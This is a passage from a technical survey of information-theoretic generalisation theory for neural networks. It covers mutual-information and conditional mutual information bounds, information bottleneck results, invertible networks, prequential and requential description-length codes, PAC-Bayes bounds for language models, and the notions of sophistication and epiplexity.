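examples is enough to keep the gap below ε, where H is the entropy of the representation. With 1 bit of entropy and a target gap of 10 points, this already exceeds $2^{60}$ examples. They also show that some sources really do require a number of examples that grows exponentially in 1/ε. The reason is that entropy is an average and says little about rare values. For example, a variable with 1 bit of entropy can take a single value 99 percent of the time and be equally likely to take any of about $2^{92}$ others the rest of the time. No feasible sample covers those rare values, so a network that has to learn their labels one by one will get about half of them wrong.

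### Information in the weights about the training set

The natural repair is to count what training puts into the encoder. The usual measure is $I(S;W)$, the information that the weights hold about the training set. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove that if the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average gap satisfies

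$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2 \cdot I(S;W)}{2n}}$$

The proof compares the trained model's loss on its own training set with its loss on an independent sample of the same size. The average loss on the independent sample equals the expected loss on new data. So a gap can arise only because W depends on S, and $I(S;W)$ measures how strong that dependence is.

A training procedure that chooses among the eight single-digit rules stores at most 3 bits about its data in the weights, so after 100 examples the average gap between training and test accuracy is at most about 10 points. The network that fitted random CIFAR-10 labels stores at least 166,000 bits about its 50,000 training images. For that network, the formula gives a limit of at least 107 points, which permits any gap because accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points.

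For ordinary networks, it is hard to show that $I(S;W)$ is small. Xu and Raginsky point out that it cannot exceed the entropy of W, which is finite when there are finitely many possible weight settings. But at 32 bits each, the 1.6 million weights of that CIFAR-10 network take 53 million bits, about a thousand times too many for a useful bound with 50,000 examples.

A more basic problem is that $I(S;W)$ can be infinite for procedures that generalise very well. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 above some unknown cutoff. One procedure puts the cutoff at the smallest training input labelled 1. With 1,000 examples, its expected error is below 0.1 percent. But the learned cutoff is an exact copy of one training input, and an exact real number contains infinitely many bits. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional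 Mutual Information*, cite a proof that every procedure that outputs a cutoff with no training errors has this problem for some distributions. The result carries over to neural networks, which can represent such cutoffs. Reporting the average of a Gaussian sample also reveals infinitely many bits about the sample.

Steinke and Zakynthinou's solution is to measure how well the trained model lets someone *recognise* the training examples, instead of how well it lets them reconstruct the examples. They imagine a pool $\tilde S$ of 2n examples from the source, arranged in n pairs. A fair coin flip for each pair decides which example goes into the training set, and the other one, the "ghost", stays out. With U for the list of coin flips, the *conditional mutual information* of the procedure is

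$$\text{CMI} = I(W;U \mid \tilde S)$$

Measuring conditional mutual information (CMI) is close to membership inference, except that the observer knows the weights and the whole pool and has unlimited computing power. CMI is at most n bits, one for each coin flip. A procedure that reveals k of its training examples and nothing about the others has a CMI of k bits, even if each example is a real number with infinitely many digits.

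The average gap is at most $\sqrt{2\ln 2\cdot \text{CMI}/n}$. If the model makes no training errors, a sharper result applies:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error on new data}] \le \frac{3\ln 2 \cdot \text{CMI}}{n}$$

In the cutoff example, a single training example determines the model, and Steinke and Zakynthinou show that the CMI is then at most $\log_2(2n)$, or 11 bits for 1,000 examples. This guarantees an average error below 2.3 percent. For the single-digit rules, 3 bits and 100 examples guarantee an error below 6.3 percent. The lookup network's outputs show which member of a pair it trained on whenever at least one has the label 1. If all the strings in the pool are different, this happens in about three quarters of the pairs, so the network's CMI is about 75 bits out of a possible 100, which is too high for either bound to guarantee anything.

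The sharper bound is at least twice the true error rate of any model that makes no training errors. Every example such a model gets wrong must be a ghost, so an error rate of ε on new data implies a CMI of at least εn bits. The Inception network trained on true CIFAR-10 labels made no training errors and got 14.25 percent of new images wrong. For a procedure that typically does this well, the best possible guarantee from the bound would be an error rate of at most about 30 percent.

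Weights can also hold a lot of information without producing a large generalisation gap. For example, a network could store a copy of its training set in weights that never affect its output. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) develops bounds based on the information in a model's predictions instead of its weights, which would exclude such a copy. Both $I(S;W)$ and CMI describe a training procedure averaged over many possible training sets, so one cannot measure them directly from a single trained network. Yang and colleagues note that CMI also requires a second sample to supply the ghost examples.

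### A bound that includes the encoder

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, combine the two kinds of compression. Apart from smaller terms and some further factors, their bound on the generalisation gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2\,\big(I(X;Z \mid Y) + I(\phi;S)\big)}{n}}$$

where φ is the encoder that training produces. The superfluous information, $I(X;Z \mid Y)$, concerns one trained encoder and asks how much its output reveals about a new input beyond the label. The encoder information, $I(\phi;S)$, concerns the training procedure and asks how much the encoder reveals about the data it was trained on. If the encoder does not depend on the training set, only the superfluous information remains. The bound then grows with the square root of the number of bits in the representation, while the conjectured bound grew exponentially.

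Any layer of a network can be Z, and the theorem uses the layer that gives the lowest bound. At the input, the encoder does nothing, so $I(\phi;S)$ is zero, but Z contains the whole input. In later layers, the encoder includes more of the trained weights, so $I(\phi;S)$ cannot decrease, while the superfluous information can shrink. For the lookup network's output layer, the superfluous information is only 0.48 bits, and the memorised labels appear in $I(\phi;S)$.

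The factors that the simplified formula omits have a large effect. Suppose a lookup network has stored 10,000 of the million strings with 20 digits. At the input layer, $I(\phi;S)$ is zero and the superfluous information is 19 bits, so the formula gives a gap of about 4 points. The actual gap is almost 50 points, so the omitted factors must raise the bound more than tenfold. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that these factors grow at most slowly as n increases, but they can still be large for a realistic training set. The theorem is best read as a guide to which quantities matter, not as a way to calculate a guarantee.

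The theorem assumes finitely many possible inputs and encoders, as on any digital computer. When the information would be infinite, Kawaguchi and colleagues allow estimates based on bins, but add a penalty for the largest change in loss that the binning could cause. Coarser bins lower the measured information but raise the penalty, so they don't necessarily improve the guarantee.

### How well the combined measure predicts the gap

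Kawaguchi and colleagues also tested whether estimates of these quantities predict the gap in trained networks. In the first experiment, networks sorted points in a plane into five classes, and training held the estimated $I(X;Z)$ close to a fixed value. The other experiments used images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes. They estimated the information in the weights by training on several samples from the same source, fitting a Gaussian to the weights each run passed through, and comparing the Gaussians. For each type of measure, the table gives the highest Pearson correlation with the gap in loss from their main comparisons.

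| Networks | Representation only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 on points in a plane | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 72 on MNIST | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 72 on Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 540 on CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

The combined measure did best in all four cases, which fits the theorem, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table. Kawaguchi and colleagues tried several estimators, ways of rescaling and ways of combining layers, and the combined measure had the most versions to choose from. With a different method of setting the noise level, the measure based on the representation alone also reached a correlation of 0.85 on CIFAR-10. The error rate on the training set, a much simpler quantity, correlated just as strongly with the gap, at −0.85. In this collection of networks, those that fitted their training data more closely had larger gaps,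 so a measure of information could predict the gap just by reflecting how closely each network fitted.

The estimates are also far from real bit counts. For the CIFAR-10 network with the lowest test loss, the estimated information at the input layer was about 59,000 bits, but an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image has only 24,576. Even at the best layer, superfluous information and encoder information added up to about 21,500, more than the 15,000 training examples. The estimates can still rank networks, but they don't give a meaningful guarantee for any of them.

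A smaller experiment on points in a plane is perhaps the most informative about compression as a test. Kawaguchi and colleagues estimated $I(X;Z)$ by sorting each unit's activity into ten bins. The estimate's correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.30 among networks trained in the ordinary way, but −0.04 among networks trained with an added penalty on information in the representation. So the measure stopped predicting generalisation when training targeted it directly. Including the weights in the measure raised the second correlation only to 0.08.

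### Networks that discard nothing

If compression of the representation were necessary for generalisation, a network that kept all the information about its input should generalise badly. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built such a network for ImageNet photographs. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and calculates

$$a' = b, \qquad b' = a + F(b)$$

where F is an ordinary stack of trained layers. To run the block backwards, one reads b directly from a′, calculates F(b) again and subtracts it from b′ to get a. This works even if F itself discards information. Image networks usually shrink the image as they go, which loses detail. The i-RevNet instead moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels, so every number survives. Information can disappear only at the very end, when the network averages over positions and calculates a score for each of the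 1,000 classes.

| Network | Can recover its input | Weights | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, a standard image network | no | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet, which the i-RevNet modifies | no | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, wide version | yes | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, narrow version | yes | 29 million | 26.7% |

The wide i-RevNet matched the standard network but had seven times as many weights. The narrow i-RevNet had about as many weights as the RevNet and was 1.5 points worse. Jacobsen and colleagues think more tuning could probably reduce this difference. Either way, a network can generalise well on a hard task without discarding any information before its final step.

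An i-RevNet arguably still compresses in a looser sense. Jacobsen and colleagues found that its layers gradually pull images of the same class together and separate the classes. They also found that running the network backwards is very sensitive in many directions, so large differences between images can become tiny differences between representations. A little noise would hide those tiny differences, and $I(X;Z)$ would fall as it did in Goldfeld and colleagues' noisy networks. The i-RevNet therefore shows that hidden layers don't have to lose information, though they may still have to cluster their inputs.

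Ordinary networks also sometimes keep all the information in their inputs. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) reports that standard ResNets were invertible after training on MNIST but not after training on CIFAR-10, and that it is hard to predict which networks will be invertible. Networks constrained to be invertible classified images about as well as standard ones.

Language models normally seem to keep all the information in a prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard transformer almost surely gives any two different prompts different representations at the last token. Their proof uses the fact that, with smooth activation functions, the distance between the two representations is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some weights separate the prompts, so the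 second case must hold. Randomly chosen starting weights have probability zero of falling in that set, and gradient descent cannot move them there. In billions of comparisons across six language models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same representation. Exceptions are possible if, for instance, the weights are rounded coarsely or two tokens have identical vectors.

They also recovered prompts exactly from a single layer's representations at all positions. Their algorithm tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first representation, then does the same for each later token in order. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem in GPT-2, where the representations uniquely determine the text and the remaining difficulty is finding it efficiently.

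Under the theorem's conditions, $I(X;Z)$ therefore equals the entropy of the prompt whether the model has learned the structure of language, has memorised random strings, or is untrained with random weights.

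## Description length: counting the bits that training puts into the weights

A *description length* is the number of bits needed to transmit an object under a stated code. Unlike $I(S;W)$ and conditional mutual information, it can be computed from a single training run.

The usual setting has a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the training inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. The two can agree in advance on anything that doesn't depend on the labels, such as a network's architecture and training procedure. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a code that treats all ten classes as equally likely takes 166,000 bits. Alice can use fewer bits in total if giving Bob a good classifier takes few bits.

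### Sending the weights

In a *two-part code*, Alice trains a network, sends its weights W, and then sends the labels using the network's predictions. The total is

$$\ell(W) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_W(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

where $\ell(W)$ is the code length of the weights and $p_W(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Bob loads the weights, runs the network on the inputs and decodes the labels. Unfortunately, a million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the labels would take without a network.

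Most of those bits are wasted, since small changes to a weight usually have little effect on the predictions. The *bits-back* argument shows how Alice can pay only for the precision that matters:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a distribution α over possible weights. Alice then trains a second distribution, β, which covers a range of weights that all predict the labels well.
2. She draws one setting W from β. To make this random choice, she uses bits from some other message that she also wants to send.
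3. She sends W, which takes $\log_2 (1/\alpha(W))$ bits, followed by the labels.
4. Bob decodes the labels. He now has everything Alice trained on, so he can repeat her training and obtain β. From β and W he works out which bits she used for the random choice, which gives him $\log_2 (1/\beta(W))$ bits of the other message for free.

On average, the net cost is

$$D[\beta \,\|\, \alpha] + \mathbb{E}_{W \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_W(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

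where the first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Rounding the weights more finely adds the same number of bits to steps 3 and 4, so it makes no difference to the total.

For example, let α be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A weight near 1 takes 3.3 bits if its standard deviation under β is 0.1, and 6.6 bits if it is 0.01. A weight that doesn't affect the predictions can keep α as its distribution and takes no bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) classes this *variational code* as a two-part code, because Alice still sends the weights explicitly.

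### Sending only labels

The *prequential code* avoids sending weights altogether:

1. Alice and Bob start with the same untrained network and the same random seed. Alice sends a first block of labels with the code that treats all classes as equally likely.
2. Both train the network on that block, which leaves them with identical copies.
3. Alice encodes the next block using the network's predictions, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
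4. Both train on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the process until no labels remain.

If they retrain after every label, the total is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{W_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

where $W_{i-1}$ are the weights after training on the first i − 1 labels. Bob ends up with Alice's final network even though she never sent him a weight. A network that learns from few examples gives a short code, because only the early labels are expensive.

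Blier and Ollivier compared these codes on the CIFAR-10 labels in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). The two-part figures include only the bits for the weights, so the true totals are higher.

| Code | Length in thousands of bits | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| All classes equally likely | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, with a compressed network | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
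| Two-part, with only 2,900 trainable numbers | over 93 | 70% |
| Variational (bits-back) | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The prequential code was about half as long as the variational one and produced a much better classifier, so a model with many weights can still give a short description. Classical theory predicts that, for a well-behaved model with d parameters and n labels, two-part and prequential codes both need about $\frac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits beyond the unavoidable randomness of the labels, so it gives no reason to expect such a difference. For a million parameters and 50,000 labels, that would be 7.8 million bits. Deep networks violate the theory's assumptions, and Blier and Ollivier left open why the variational code did so badly.

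With the prequential code, a large network can overfit the first few blocks and then predict the next ones badly, which lengthens the code. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted better than chance after 1,000 labels, but its total code length fell below that of the equal-probability code only after 5,000. Switching between copies of the network trained for different lengths of time reduced this extra length.

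Blier and Ollivier also used the variational code to train networks on MNIST digits. With true labels, about half of the total length was information in the weights. With random labels, the weights held no information and the total settled at the length of the equal-probability code. Storing a random label in the weights saves 3.32 bits when Alice sends the label but adds at least as many to the description of the weights, so it doesn't reduce the total that training minimises. Ordinary training doesn't count the bits in the weights, and the networks of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues did store random labels. For CIFAR-10 with random labels, the total is at least about 166,000 bits whether a network has memorised the labels or learned nothing, so telling these outcomes apart requires measuring the bits in the weights separately from the bits used to send the labels.

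### Regret and excess description length

Two recent papers split the prequential length in different ways. Yang and colleagues subtract the code length of the training labels under the final network, which gives the *regret*:

$$R = L_{\text{preq}} - n L_S$$

Here $L_S$ is the final network's average loss on its training labels, in bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract what the final network would need for n new labels from the same source:

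$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n L_{\mathcal{D}}$$

where $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ is its average loss on new data. Subtracting the second definition from the first removes $L_{\text{preq}}$ and leaves $n(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_S)$, which is n times the generalisation gap. So

$$R = \text{EDL} + n \times \text{gap}$$

For example, suppose Alice sends 1,000 labels in 1,500 bits, and the final network has a loss of 0.05 bits per label on the training data and 0.40 on new data. The regret is 1,500 − 50 = 1,450 bits, and the excess description length is 1,500 − 400 = 1,100 bits. They differ by 350 bits, which is the gap between training loss and loss on new data, summed over the 1,000 labels.

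Alice sent the 1,100 extra bits because the earlier networks predicted new labels less well than the final one. These bits measure the structure that the network learned along the way. The 350 bits are the final network's extra saving on its training labels compared with new ones, and that saving must come from information about this particular sample. It resembles unintended memorisation as Morris and colleagues define it, except that the baseline is the network's own performance on new data instead of a reference model.

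The split is arithmetically exact, but excess description length only roughly counts the bits of structure in the final weights. Suppose two training procedures both end with a perfect classifier for evenly balanced yes-or-no labels. Under the first, the network guesses at random for the first 100 labels and is always right afterwards, which gives an excess description length of 100 bits. Under the second, it guesses for the first 500 labels and scores 500 bits, although it learns the same rule. Donoway and colleagues accept this dependence on the procedure because procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. The measure also excludes anything the network had already learned before this training, so a pretrained model that can already do a task scores close to zero.

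The regret and the excess description length must also come from the same coding protocol to differ by n times the gap. Donoway and colleagues update the network after each example or batch, while Yang and colleagues retrain it on growing blocks, for up to 200 passes through the data. These procedures give different prequential lengths, so the relation does not hold between a regret from one and an excess description length from the other.

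### Random labels and other simple cases

When Alice encodes a label, the network has not yet trained on it, so on average its code length equals the network's loss on new data at that moment. The expected excess description length is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\mathcal{D}}(W_{i-1}) - L_{\mathcal{D}}(W_n)\big]$$

where $W_n$ are the final weights. It is positive only if predictions for new data are better at the end than they were on average during training.

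This explains why random labels score near zero. With ten equally likely classes, the best possible loss on new labels is 3.32 bits per label, before and after training. If a network starts by giving every class equal probability and keeps doing so for new images while it memorises the training labels, every term in the sum is zero. For CIFAR-10, the regret is then about 166,000 bits, all from the generalisation gap.

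Memorising random labels can raise the loss on new data, although Donoway and colleagues state that it leaves the loss unchanged. Their statement holds only if the network stays uncertain about new inputs. If it instead gives an arbitrary class a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, its loss on new random labels is 5.86 bits. If the network becomes more confident as training goes on, later losses are higher than earlier ones and the excess description length is negative. Donoway and colleagues allow for negative values when training damages generalisation. An excess description length near or below zero is consistent with any amount of memorised data. In a preview of their fine-tuning experiments with language models, they report that randomly permuting the labels brought it close to zero.

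Their other toy models show why a given score can be hard to interpret. If a rule saves 1 bit on 1 percent of inputs, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits, so structure that matters only for rare inputs barely affects the score. In another model, the network must train on at least one example of each of 100 equally common concepts. Covering them all takes about 519 random examples, and the score rises fastest as the last concepts appear. In a task with a fixed answer format, such as "The answer is X", the early part of the score mostly reflects learning the format. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the bits of the answer itself.

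A single label can also carry many bits of information. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally plausible, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" for some input. If the label turns out to be "yes", it takes 10 bits to encode and identifies the rule. It carries that much only because it is so unlikely, and the average over both possible labels is about 0.01 bits. The mutual information between a label and the rule can never exceed the label's entropy, so Donoway and colleagues are mistaken when they write that it can be large even when that entropy is small.

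### Does regret predict the gap?

Yang and colleagues calculated the regret of 540 networks, each trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, with various depths, batch sizes and strengths of weight decay. Among the networks with training accuracy above 85 percent, regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap in loss. The correlation was 0.25 for an estimate of $I(S;W)$ and 0.84 for the combined measure of Kawaguchi and colleagues. For 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, the correlation for regret was again about 0.9 or higher. Three of those networks had negative regret because they had barely fitted their training data.

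Part of this correlation is automatic. Dividing the identity by n shows that regret per label is the gap plus the excess description length per label, so the regret already includes the gap it is supposed to predict. If the two parts were independent across networks and had equal variance, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of 0.71. If they were still independent but the excess description length per label had slightly less than a fifth of the gap's variance, the correlation would be 0.92.

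The prequential code also uses each block as a test, since the network has not trained on a block when Alice encodes it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the last block contained roughly an eighth of the images, and a network trained on all the others predicted their labels. Its loss on that block is close to an ordinary test loss. The regret is therefore a practical way to estimate the gap without setting data aside, but the correlation is weak evidence that the description length of the weights explains generalisation. A more informative test would compare the gap with the excess description length alone.

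Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the link. They prove that, under a certain condition, the expected regret is at least

$$I(W; Y^n \mid X^n) + \mathbb{E}\, D[p \,\|\, p_{\text{preq}}]$$

where $X^n$ and $Y^n$ are the training inputs and labels, $p$ is the true distribution of the labels given the inputs, and $p_{\text{preq}}$ is the distribution that the prequential code implies. The mutual information is what the weights reveal about the labels to someone who already knows the source and the inputs, so it counts memorised label noise. The divergence is the number of extra bits the code needs because the network has to learn the source as it goes along. When each input has only one possible label, there is no noise to memorise and only the divergence remains.

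The condition is that the final network assigns the training labels at least as high a probability as an observer who knows the source, the inputs and the weights. Yang and colleagues note that it can fail under strong memorisation. If the weights identify every label, the observer assigns the labels a probability of 1, but a network with a training loss of 0.01 bits per label on 50,000 labels assigns them a probability of only $2^{-500}$.

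The condition is stricter than they suggest. The probabilities of all possible label sequences sum to 1 for both the network and the observer, so if the network gives one sequence a higher probability than the observer does, it must give another a lower one. The condition can therefore hold for every sequence only if the two distributions are identical. This matters little when a network fits its data closely, because the expected regret falls short of the stated sum by at most the final network's expected code length for its training labels, which is 500 bits in this example.

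A test-error bound derived from the theorem has a more serious problem. It includes the bits needed to record which examples were in the training set, and these alone make the bound so loose that even a network that gets every test label wrong satisfies it.

### Why a short description limits overfitting

More useful bounds come from the counting argument behind Occam's razor, which also works for models that make some training errors. For one model chosen before anyone sees the data, with losses between 0 and 1, the chance that its true loss exceeds its training loss by more than t is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. To cover all models at once, fix a prefix code in advance and allow a model with code length $\ell(h)$ a failure probability of $\delta\, 2^{-\ell(h)}$. For any prefix code these probabilities sum to at most δ. Solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

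$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ell(h) \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A model with a 1,000-bit description and 50,000 training examples therefore has a gap of at most about 8 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The *PAC-Bayes* version of the bound covers weights drawn from a distribution β. Apart from small terms, it replaces $\ell(h)$ with $D[\beta \,\|\, \alpha]$, the description length of the weights in the bits-back argument.

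The guarantee extends only to new data from the same source. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve problems made up of nested subproblems. Some models received the full solution so far, while others received only the current subproblem. Given enough data, both kinds did well on new problems like those in training. When solutions were modestly longer than those in training, the models that received the full solution so far failed, while the others stayed accurate. A model that receives the full solution so far can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the final answer throughout the training data. This shortcut can have a shorter description than the correct rule, and it counts as learned structure as long as the source stays the same.

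### Bounds for language models

To get a useful number from this theory, we need a valid code for the model that is short compared with the training data. A common estimate of the information in a model is the prequential code length minus the data's code length under the final model. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no message of that length from which Bob could reconstruct the model. He could reconstruct it from the full prequential code, but for a language model that code includes the whole training text in compressed form. For models with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, it was longer than a list of the weights at 32 bits each.

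*Requential coding* avoids most of this cost by letting the model train on text that it generates itself. The model that Alice wants to send is the student. At each step it generates a numbered series of candidate batches, and Bob can generate the same series because he has the same student and random seed. Alice also has a teacher, a model that trains on the real data. She picks one candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution, and sends Bob its number. Both then train the student on that batch. If $P_t$ is the student's distribution over batches at step t and $Q_t$ is the teacher's, the total cost over T steps is about

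$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D[Q_t \,\|\, P_t]$$

bits, plus a small overhead per step. Suppose the data are coin flips, the student expects heads half the time and the teacher expects heads 90 percent of the time. Sending particular flips would take 1 bit each. In a large batch, sending some random sample from the teacher's distribution takes about 0.53 bits per flip, and almost nothing once the student agrees with the teacher.

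In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, each token took one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits than with the prequential code. Larger models needed fewer bits to reach a given loss. For language models of up to about a billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the generalisation bound was tighter than one that assumes 4 bits per weight with no loss of accuracy. The bound also tightened as models grew, because the code length grew more slowly than the number of parameters. If that trend continued indefinitely, the bound on the generalisation gap would shrink to zero.

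Qiu and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The upper bound on its loss was lowest after about one pass, because after that the description grew faster than the training loss fell. This fits the idea that repetition leads to memorisation, though a rising upper bound doesn't prove that the true loss rises. The code length can only grow during training, so it still includes anything the model has since forgotten. The guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher it imitates. Finding the right candidates would take exponentially long, but the bound only requires that the code exists. The same code can measure how much structure a dataset contains, which is the idea behind epiplexity.

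The generalization gap is easier to bound for fine-tuning, because the pretrained model was fixed before anyone saw the fine-tuning data and only the change to it has to be described. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) used this to obtain the first meaningful guarantees for billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The description must still be very short. With 10,000 training problems, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points requires a description of fewer than 300 bits.

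They first trained a teacher with an ordinary LoRA adapter. They then trained a student to imitate it, using an adapter with very few trainable numbers (the method works with as few as one), which they rounded to a small set of values. The bound depends only on the final description, so the teacher's size and the length of the search don't affect it. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy, and its description was on average about 15,000 times shorter than the teacher's. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy and exceeded that of the original model by 9 to 51 percent. In these domains, most of the measured improvement therefore cannot come from memorised answers.

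### Passing a research strategy through a short message

The same reasoning can explain why researchers overfit less than one might expect when they test hundreds of models on the same validation set, the data they use to compare models. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) proposed that successful strategies have short descriptions, and tested this with AI research agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus. An agent can start with no memory of earlier work, so the experimenters could control exactly what information it received.

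One agent, the explorer, spent up to several hundred rounds improving a model, using its validation scores as a guide. Another instance summarised the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent, the reproducer, then received only this message and the training data. The tasks covered eight datasets, including image classification and language modelling. With 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5 percent of the explorer's result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points where the explorer had set a new best score. With an empty message, it only matched the explorer's first attempt. One language-modelling strategy still worked when shortened to 16 tokens, but not when shortened to 8, which left out details such as the batch size.

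Bertran and colleagues also limited what the explorer could learn from the validation set. After each attempt, it learned only whether the new model was better than the best so far. On all eight datasets, it did at least as well as when it saw full scores. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories leading to the seventh improvement, so only about 24 bits from the validation set could influence the last model. For 5,000 validation examples, the simplest form of the bound limits the gap to 4.7 percentage points. A sharper form gave limits of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification datasets, and the observed gaps were all smaller.

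To check that the test could fail, the experimenters gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 points, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the score on data the agent had never seen. At each of these 38 points, the reproducer failed to match the explorer, even with 128 tokens. It failed at only 6 of the other 64. This result follows partly from the experiment's design, because many of these explorers had trained on validation examples that the reproducer did not have.

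The messages are short only because both agents already know a great deal about machine learning, so a few abbreviations are enough to specify an architecture and an optimiser. If that knowledge included the validation data, for instance from the agent's own training set, the argument would fail. The formal guarantee for the messages is also loose: with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, a 32-token message allows a gap of about 20 points. Above all, the short message limits only how much information from the validation set the strategy can contain. The reproducer still trains its network on the full training set, and that network can memorise as much of it as its weights can hold.

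## Separating structure from noise in the data

The codes in the previous section measure how many bits a network takes from its data, but not how much there was to learn. The total information in the data does not measure this either. A million coin flips have close to the highest Kolmogorov complexity possible for a million-bit string, and a million zeros have almost none, yet neither contains anything to learn. A million bits of English text fall between the two in complexity and contain a great deal to learn. Measuring structure therefore requires splitting the total into one part for regularities and another for noise.

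### Sophistication

Andrei Kolmogorov proposed such a split in a 1974 talk, according to the survey *Algorithmic statistics* (2016). One describes a string x in two steps, first giving a set S that contains x and then saying which member of S it is. The second step normally takes about $\log_2 |S|$ bits. If no description of x given S is more than c bits shorter than that, x is a *typical* member of S. The *sophistication* of x is the length of the shortest description of a set in which x is typical:

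$$\text{soph}_c(x) = \min_S \big\{ K(S) : K(x \mid S) > \log_2 |S| - c \big\}$$

where K is Kolmogorov complexity.

For example, let x have 1,000 binary digits, with a zero in every odd position and a coin flip in every even one. It isn't typical of all 1,000-digit strings, because it takes about 500 bits to describe and most of them take about 1,000. It is typical of the strings with zeros in the odd positions, a set that takes only a few words to describe. It is also typical of the set that contains only x, but describing that set takes about 500 bits, because the description has to include every coin flip. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* compares a model's needless description of noise to overfitting. The sophistication of x is therefore only the few bits needed to describe the rule. Random strings and repeating strings both have sophistication near zero.

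No program can compute sophistication. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) explains that a program can keep improving its upper bounds on the trade-off between the description of a set and its size, but in general nobody can tell when the bounds have reached the true values. Sophistication is also unstable with respect to the tolerance c, as *m-sophistication* (2010) notes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a given formal system cannot prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits.

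Sophistication puts no limit on computation, so it counts many complex objects as simple. This is a more serious problem for machine learning. In chess, a short program could find the best move in any position by searching every continuation, so a complete table of best moves has low sophistication. But nobody can run that program, and a network that plays well needs megabytes of learned strategy.

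Simply adding a time limit to the definition doesn't work. Finzi and colleagues show that a short general-purpose interpreter with a built-in timeout could then count as the "structure" of every string, and everything specific to the string would count as noise. All strings would therefore get about the same small score.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues instead consider a random dataset from some source, which this section calls X, and an observer with limited computing time T. They allow only programs that can do two things within that time: draw samples from a probability distribution over datasets, and calculate the probability of any given dataset. Among these programs, they take the one with the shortest total description:

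$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big] \Big\}$$

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. *Epiplexity* is the first part of the minimum, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, and measures structure. *Time-bounded entropy* is the second, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, and measures whatever looks like noise to this observer. Here are three simple sources of a million bits:

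| Source | Shannon entropy | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 | small constant | about 1,000,000 |
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 | small constant | about 1 |
| Pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed | 256 | small constant | about 1,000,000 |

A short program that gives every string the same probability is already optimal for coin flips. For the repeating strings, a short program can encode the pattern, so all that remains to specify is which of two digits comes first.

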